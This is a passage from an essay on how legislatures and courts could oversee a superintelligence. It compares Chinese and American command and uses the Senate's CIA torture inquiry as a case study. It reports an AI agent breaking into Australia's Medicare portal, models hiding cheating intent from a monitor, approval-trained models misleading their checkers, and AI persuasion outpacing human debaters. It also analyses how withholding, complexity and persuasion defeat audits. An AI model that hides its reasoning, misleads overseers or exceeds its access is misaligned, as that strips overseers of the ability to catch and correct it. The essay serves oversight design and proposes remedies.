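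With an obedient system, Deng would not have had to tell Xu anything. The residents could not have persuaded the machines to turn back, and the retired officers might have learned of the order only after it had been carried out. A leader who expects refusals may also hesitate to give an order, so the willingness of people like Xu to refuse can matter even when it fails to stop a massacre. Nobody can measure how often this has deterred Chinese leaders.

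### What might hold the Party back

Party leaders have good reasons of their own to keep a superintelligence out of one man's hands. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, his supporters humiliated, imprisoned or killed many of his former comrades. Deng, whom Mao purged twice in those years, later warned against concentrating too much power in one person. The survivors introduced retirement rules and a two-term limit for the presidency, and for a time the Party and the army had different leaders. In 2012 Svolik could cite China as a country where leadership changes were regular and institutionalized.

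Some Chinese scholars have defended shared command. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, argued in *China's Collective Presidency* (2014) that the Party's top committee made better decisions than an American president because its members brought different information and experience. His argument would apply well to a superintelligence, because a single commander could easily overlook something important. But China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi took a third term as Party leader in 2022. On Svolik's theory, such limits last only while a leader's allies can punish him for breaking them.

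Other Chinese writers defend unified command. The Party school's journal, which Mulvenon quotes, calls the chairman's authority a "secret weapon" that defeated Zhang Guotao and Lin Biao. Zhang tried to split the Red Army in the 1930s, and the Party accuses Lin, then the defense minister, of plotting a coup in 1971. Divided command of an army can lead to civil war, and two factions with access to the same superintelligence might be worse. But the Party's history also shows why it might not want a superintelligence that only its leader could command. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, several leaders had his widow and three of her allies arrested. They succeeded because the head of the leaders' guards joined them, which an AI guard loyal to Mao's chosen circle would not have done.

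The Party has some experience of dividing control of force. Commissars share command with officers, and for decades the army stored most nuclear warheads separately from the missiles. The People's Armed Police, which handles riots, answered to both the government and the military commission until 2018, and now answers to the commission alone. Many dictatorships go further and have rival security services watch the army, but Saunders writes that the PLA's autonomy has kept this "off the table" in China. The Party could require keys from several leaders before a superintelligence accepted an order. That arrangement would be hard to protect from a chairman who can investigate the other key holders.

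Supporters of one-party rule say that it acts faster and plans further ahead. They can point to China's power industry, which in 2024 added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, several times as much as the United States did. Large data centers need that power. But long plans can also preserve mistakes. The government kept its one-child policy until the end of 2015, more than twenty years after the birth rate had fallen too low to sustain the population. Centralization can also slow decisions. Snape notes that requiring subordinates to ask for instructions may create logjams.

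Chinese researchers, like American ones, disagree about how to make AI safe. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed an international appeal in October 2025 for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese scholars of military AI see superintelligence as a long-term risk and favor addressing it through state control and international rules. The Review also reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit national security. That reading is reasonable given the pressure on Anthropic, but it omits a judge's ruling in the company's favor.

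### Washington and Beijing compared

China's system has the advantage of clarity. The chairman would settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5. If a superintelligence began to malfunction, everyone would know whose permission they needed to shut it down, and no company would sue. The disadvantage is that nobody below the chairman could safely shut it down against his wishes.

The Party has also removed leaders more readily than the US Senate, which has never convicted a president. It forced out Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Both men led the Party, but Deng chaired the military commission, and he took part in removing them. Xi holds both posts. The Central Committee could in principle replace him, but its members have just watched dozens of colleagues lose their seats. If Congress fails to remove an American president, the president must still leave when the term ends or openly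 defy the Constitution.

An obedient superintelligence would weaken American courts and elections too, but a president who wanted to become a dictator would still have to defeat judges, state governments and an opposition party, any of which might raise the alarm in time. China's chairman would start with fewer opponents, and he could use the Party's discipline inspectors against them.

The press may be the largest difference. The American public learned of the My Lai massacre after about 20 months, because a former soldier wrote to members of Congress and a reporter found the story. The record of Xu's trial stayed secret for 35 years, until somebody released the video. In both countries the truth came out because a person had heard what happened or kept the evidence. If the orders had gone only to machines, neither Congress nor the Chinese public would have had such a witness.

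## The Senate's inquiry into the CIA and overseers who depend on the overseen

When no witness comes forward, overseers have to work from records, which the body under investigation usually keeps. The US Senate's intelligence committee relied on the CIA's own records during the more than five years it spent studying how the agency had detained and questioned suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. The committee learned a great deal, largely because CIA officers had written frankly to one another, apparently without expecting senators to read their messages. The overseers of a superintelligence could not count on finding such frank records.

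### An inquiry on the CIA's computers

The detention program began in 2002 and held at least 119 people. For four years the CIA described the program's methods only to the committee's chairman and vice chairman. The other members first heard about them on 6 September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush publicly disclosed the program. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, presented the methods as minimally harmful and mentioned a "tummy slap".

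In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two interrogations. Hayden told the committee that he would have handed the tapes over if it had asked. But Senator Dianne Feinstein, who later led the inquiry, recalled that the committee had not known the tapes existed (Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*). CIA emails later showed that officers had destroyed them in 2005, shortly after the agency's lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them.

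Hayden offered the written cables from the interrogations as a substitute. A few staff members read them over many months and found brutal, round-the-clock questioning, very different from what he had described in his briefing. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

The committee wanted copies of the files in its own offices. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead offered a secure building in northern Virginia, where the agency would set up and run a separate computer network for the inquiry. According to *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein, 2014), the CIA delivered more than six million pages without an index, after outside contractors had read each page several times. At two minutes a page, one person would have needed about 105 working years to read them. The CIA also supplied the search tool that the committee's staff requested.

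In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had previously been able to open were gone. Feinstein counted about 870 documents or pages removed in February and another 50 in May. CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed contractors, then said that the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) says the agency removed 926 documents that it had released through a clerical error, before lawyers could check whether the president might withhold them, and later returned most of them. On either account, the CIA took back evidence without telling the investigators, who could notice only because they had already seen it.

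### The search of the investigators' files

Panetta had also asked CIA employees to summarize the material going to the Senate. Their drafts, later known as the Panetta review, acknowledged serious wrongdoing, and in 2010 the committee's staff came across them using the CIA's search tool. Nobody has firmly established how the staff got access to them. Officials told PBS that a glitch in the agency's firewall had let the staff see the drafts, CIA security reviewers thought somebody had gone straight to a restricted folder, and Feinstein did not rule out a whistleblower. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the staff's side of the network, but the staff had printed copies. When the CIA officially disputed parts of the committee's study in 2013, the staff took some of the printed pages to a safe in the Senate, because in them CIA employees had acknowledged things the agency was now denying.

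In January 2014 two CIA lawyers had three computer specialists search the Senate staff's drive for the review. One lawyer had decided alone that this was legal, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The director, by then John Brennan, ordered a halt on 14 January, but the agency's Office of Security still ran a keyword search of all the staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The inspector general's public *Summary of Report* (2014) found that all five employees had acted improperly and that the three specialists had shown "a lack of candor" in interviews. It also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. The department prosecuted nobody on either side.

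The CIA could point out in its defense that it and the committee had wanted to start quickly and had never signed a final agreement about access. Every time the staff logged in, they accepted a warning that the agency might monitor them. The files also contained the real names of informants, which the agency had a legal duty to protect. A board that Brennan appointed under a former senator, Evan Bayh, accepted much of this defense and found that the security office had read only five emails, none of them important. GantNews' *No penalty for CIA employees accused of spying on Senate* (2015) reported that the five employees received no penalty.

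The same board confirmed that the agency monitored the entire network, including the Senate's side. An agency that can see which files its investigators open can prepare an answer to whatever they have found and stay silent about the rest. The CIA may never have used its monitoring this way, since following the staff through six million pages would have taken many analysts, but a commander could assign that job to a superintelligence permanently.

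### What the committee could publish

On 9 December 2014 the committee released a 500-page summary, with 7% of the text blacked out. The committee's staff had checked 20 cases in which the CIA claimed that coercion had produced vital intelligence, and concluded that none of the claims held up. They also concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and its own inspector general. Six of the committee's 15 members had voted against the study, and the CIA still disputed important parts of it.

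Critics could fairly object that the investigators interviewed nobody. Feinstein replied that a criminal inquiry into the same events had made interviews impossible, that documents from the time are more reliable than memories, and that the staff had used records of earlier interviews with the officials involved. Her reply is convincing about what happened in the cells, but less so about why officials believed it was justified.

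The summary became public almost six years after the program ended, so the inquiry could correct the record and influence later policy but could not protect any of the 119 prisoners. The inquiry also worked only because interrogators had to report to headquarters in writing. An AI system that runs an operation by itself has no headquarters to report to, so its designers would have to make it keep a record, and the system would have information about who would read it.

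### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists describe two ways for a legislature to watch an agency, using terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators choose some of an agency's decisions and examine them on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the right to see information, complain and sue, and step in when someone complains or sues. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly come to prefer alarms, because legislators on patrol spend most of their time examining innocent decisions, whereas a complaint directs them to a problem that some voter cares about.

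Oversight by patrol needs complete records and inspectors who can recognize an abuse, while oversight by alarm needs a victim or bystander who notices the harm, knows roughly who caused it and can reach somebody with power. The CIA's prisoners could not complain to Congress from secret cells. A newspaper raised the alarm that led to the Senate study, which was itself a very long patrol.

A superintelligence would weaken alarms wherever people did not notice what it was doing. A judge would not notice it reading his messages, and a voter who received a letter written especially for her would not know that her neighbor had received a different one. People would still complain about open uses, such as deciding who gets a pension, but overseers would have to find most of the secret abuses through patrols.

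Scholars have long disagreed about whether laymen can oversee experts. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a debate between those who think that expert officials will always mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it away, and those who think that oversight prevents this. *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a later book by the same writers, argues that people can learn from an expert whose interests differ from theirs if the expert faces a penalty for lying, might be found out, or has to visibly give something up to make the claim. Prison and disgrace can deter a human commander but not a superintelligence, so its overseers would depend almost entirely on the chance of catching it in a lie.

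### Facts withheld

The simplest way to defeat an overseer is to withhold the facts, and ordinary delay can have much the same effect. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public statistics. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes almost 100 pages of official emails and texts that show how slowly news of the breach spread.

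| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it, at the latest | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | about 19 September | 92 |

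For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI probably had nothing to withhold, because it did not know what its own agent had done until it found the breach in a review of what it described as billions of training and test runs. It then waited about four more weeks, which it said it spent checking the facts, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only part of the story. He also supported making such reports compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

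A duty to report would shorten the second delay but not the first, because nobody can report something before finding it. Australia also started from OpenAI's assurance that the agent had seen no patient records. Services Australia could test its own portal and confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had done.

OpenAI eventually sent the email, but a president who had used a superintelligence against an opponent would have no reason to send one. The legal duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" would fall on that president, who would have the most to hide.

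### Facts too complex to judge

Suppose a commander withholds nothing, and a legislature can examine any decision the system makes. If a fraction *a* of decisions are abuses, auditors draw *n* decisions at random, and they recognize a fraction *d* of the abuses they look at, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of decisions are abuses and the auditors examine 200 decisions. If they recognize 90% of the abuses they examine, they have about an 84% chance of catching at least one. If the decisions are so technical that they recognize only 5%, that chance falls to about 10%. To get back to 84%, they would have to examine about 3,600 decisions, eighteen times as many, and each would probably take longer to understand.

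Repeating audits can help. Twelve monthly audits, each with a 10% chance of catching an abuse, would catch at least one in about 70% of years. But this assumes that auditors recognize a random 5% of abuses. If they instead recognize one kind in twenty and miss the rest, they will never catch a commander who sticks to the other kinds, however many audits they run. Random audits are also much better at finding repeated abuses than single ones. If one decision in a million is an order to prepare a self-coup, an audit of 200 decisions has about a 0.02% chance of finding it, even with excellent auditors.

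No one knows how large *d* would be for a superintelligence, but researchers have measured something like it with existing models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one for cheating on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 95% of the more serious cheating when it could read the stronger one's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and results. When the researchers penalized the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave that intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. So auditors may do well as long as they can read honest reasoning, but whoever controls the training can deprive them of it, even by accident.

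*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues published in April 2025, is less encouraging. They treated oversight as a contest and rated models the way chess players are rated. They then estimated how often a weak model could supervise one rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the better chess player scores about 91% in games against the weaker one. The weak model could use a chain of intermediate models, each checking the next.

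| Task | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 52% |
| Finding the hidden killers in the party game Mafia | 14% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10% |
| A war game | 9% |

These games are artificial, and the estimates come from curves fitted to a limited range of models. The differences between tasks may matter more than any single estimate. Oversight worked best when the stronger side had to argue openly before a judge, and much worse when the overseer had to find something hidden.

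### Overseers persuaded

An auditor who suspects an abuse will normally ask for an explanation, and a superintelligence might give one that convinces her even if it is false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how persuasive AI has become. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

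| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI, in the experiments with the debaters | 13.9 points |

The effect extended to donations. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity.

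Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage mainly to volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. If an auditor needed ten minutes to check each claim, a 14-minute conversation would take her about six hours to check. How often a persuader's claims were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

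Senators and judges might resist better than paid survey participants, because they are used to lobbyists and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an oversight committee would hear from the system every week, and each conversation could renew the effect. The models tested were also from 2025 and early 2026, none of which is considered superintelligent.

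A model can mislead its judges without intending to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in a 2025 conference paper that ordinary training on human approval can have this effect. After such training, a model's answers were no more accurate, but people who had a few minutes to check each one accepted false answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. A superintelligence trained to satisfy its overseers might learn to mislead them in the same way.

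Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when its messages had to be as short and as slow as a human's. A committee could use this as a defense by accepting only short written answers, each with a few claims that somebody checks before the next question. The committee would learn much less per hour, and the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. These limits would work well alongside the Gladstone report's rule against questioning a persuasive AI alone.

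Withholding, complexity and persuasion each reduce an audit's power by preventing auditors from reporting some abuses. The table is again based on an assumed abuse rate of 1% and an audit of 200 decisions.

| Abuses with a true record | Of those, abuses the auditors recognize | Of those, abuses they still report after hearing the explanation | Chance of reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 84% |
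| 100% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 16% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 22% |

The last row is the most worrying because no single weakness in it looks disastrous. A legislature could review its arrangements one at a time, find each half effective, and not realize that, with all of them combined, nearly four in five audits would miss everything.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

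A log that reveals tampering is the cheapest remedy, and it relies on old, public mathematics. A computer turns each entry into a short string of characters called a "hash", and changing even one comma in the entry produces a completely different hash. Each entry also includes the hash of the one before, so altering or deleting an entry changes every hash after it. If the data center sent its latest hash every evening to the clerks of both houses and the Supreme Court, the clerks could prove that a commander had rewritten the previous day's orders. With such a log, the Senate's investigators would have learned about the 926 missing documents on the day they vanished.

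The auditors should draw their sample at random, and only after the commander has sealed the day's log, so that nobody can clean up the chosen files in advance. The clerks could check the hashes on an ordinary laptop, so they could verify this part of the arrangement themselves and take very little on trust.

A hash cannot show that the system wrote a false entry or left one out. Overseers need a measurement from outside the system to detect either. An engineer who answers to the legislature could read the data center's electricity meter and compare it with the computing work in the log. If the log accounted for only 80% of the power, somebody would have to explain the rest. This check would not detect a small abuse hidden inside a large legitimate task, since reading one senator's mail takes hardly any electricity.

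### People who know

Overseers who talk to researchers directly get information that has not passed through the commander. Researchers know which tests a model failed and what their managers decided not to write down. Overseers can easily lose this access. During the Senate study, the CIA would not instruct its employees to give interviews while prosecutors were investigating. A statute could give a committee the right to question any researcher without a manager present.

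Researchers will understand less of the work as AI does more of it, so a legislature should question them early and keep its own record of the answers.

Whistleblowers can raise the alarm when victims do not know they are victims. In August 2019 an American intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within the seven days the law allowed, so the inspector general told the committees that it existed. Congress received it in late September, and the House impeached Trump in December. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

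That alarm worked because several officials had listened to the president's telephone call and some of them talked about it. A state that wants whistleblowers to report on a superintelligence therefore has to let them witness how it is used, for instance by requiring two officials from different agencies to be present whenever anyone gives the system an order. Designers could also make a law-following AI report illegal orders to a committee without being asked. Those reports would be useful, but a lack of reports wouldn't prove that no illegal orders had been given, because the committee would again be trusting the system it was supposed to watch.

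### An AI for the legislature and the courts

People alone could not read the records of a superintelligence, so the overseers would need AI of their own, as Forethought recommends. The Senate's investigators had a primitive version of this, a search tool that the CIA had built and ran. It worked well enough to find the Panetta review, but the CIA could see what the staff used it for. If the executive supplied Congress with an AI assistant on the same terms, Congress could search faster but would gain no independence from the executive.

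The overseers' system would add independent knowledge only if it ran on machines that the legislature or the courts control and came from a different maker than the system under inspection. Two models from the same laboratory might share blind spots or a secret loyalty. A country with only one laboratory near the frontier may be unable to meet the second condition, and its overseers would then have to use an older or weaker model. Estimates by Engels and his colleagues suggest that such a model would often miss what a much stronger system had hidden.

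Overseers can at least measure how well their system detects abuse. An outside team could slip a hundred invented abuses into copies of the records and count how many the system flags. If it flags five, the committee knows that its *d* is about 5% and that a clean audit is weak evidence of the commander's innocence. Real abuses may be subtler than the invented ones, so the true figure is probably lower, but running this test every month would at least keep the committee from trusting clean audits too much.

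Another approach is to have two strong systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, as rival expert witnesses do in court. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they had not read. People answered 60% correctly without help and 88% correctly after reading a debate between two AI models that had read the story. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a computer had checked against the story. A court could use the same procedure only if it had trustworthy records to quote from, which is another reason to seal the logs first. The two debaters would also have to really oppose each other, and copies of one model might not.

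A legislature that acquired a superintelligence only to match the president's would create a second commander. If the two branches came into conflict, each would have a system capable of attacking the other's. An inspector's system only needs to read, compare and explain, so its makers could leave it without a network connection or any other means of acting on the world. That would make it much less valuable to anyone who wanted to take it over. The committee would still have to trust it to explain truthfully, and its explanations alone can do plenty of harm.

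### Publication

A committee that the system has persuaded in private cannot easily tell. If the committee publishes the explanation it received, engineers, foreign governments and the opposition's lawyers can challenge it, and at least some of them will not have been talking to the same system. People who recognize themselves in the published record may also raise the alarm. In Australia, Senator Fatima Payman asked for documents that the government then had to table in Parliament, so the public can read that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the Medicare matter.

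Publication requires the public to trust fewer additional people or machines than any other remedy, but the overseen body usually helps decide what is published. The executive returned the Senate's summary in August 2014 with so much blacked out that Feinstein thought it could no longer support its own findings. The two sides then argued over the deletions for four months. A superintelligence could argue over each deletion far more skillfully, and some of its secrets, such as a method for making a pathogen, should stay secret. A statute could require every order to be published automatically after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the commander persuades a judge to keep that order secret.

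In 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence released 500 pages of its *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, remained classified, but the committee had sent copies to the White House, the CIA and other agencies so that officials could learn from it. The published pages could not be recalled, but in 2015 the committee's next chairman, Richard Burr, asked for the copies of the full study back, and several agencies returned theirs in 2017.
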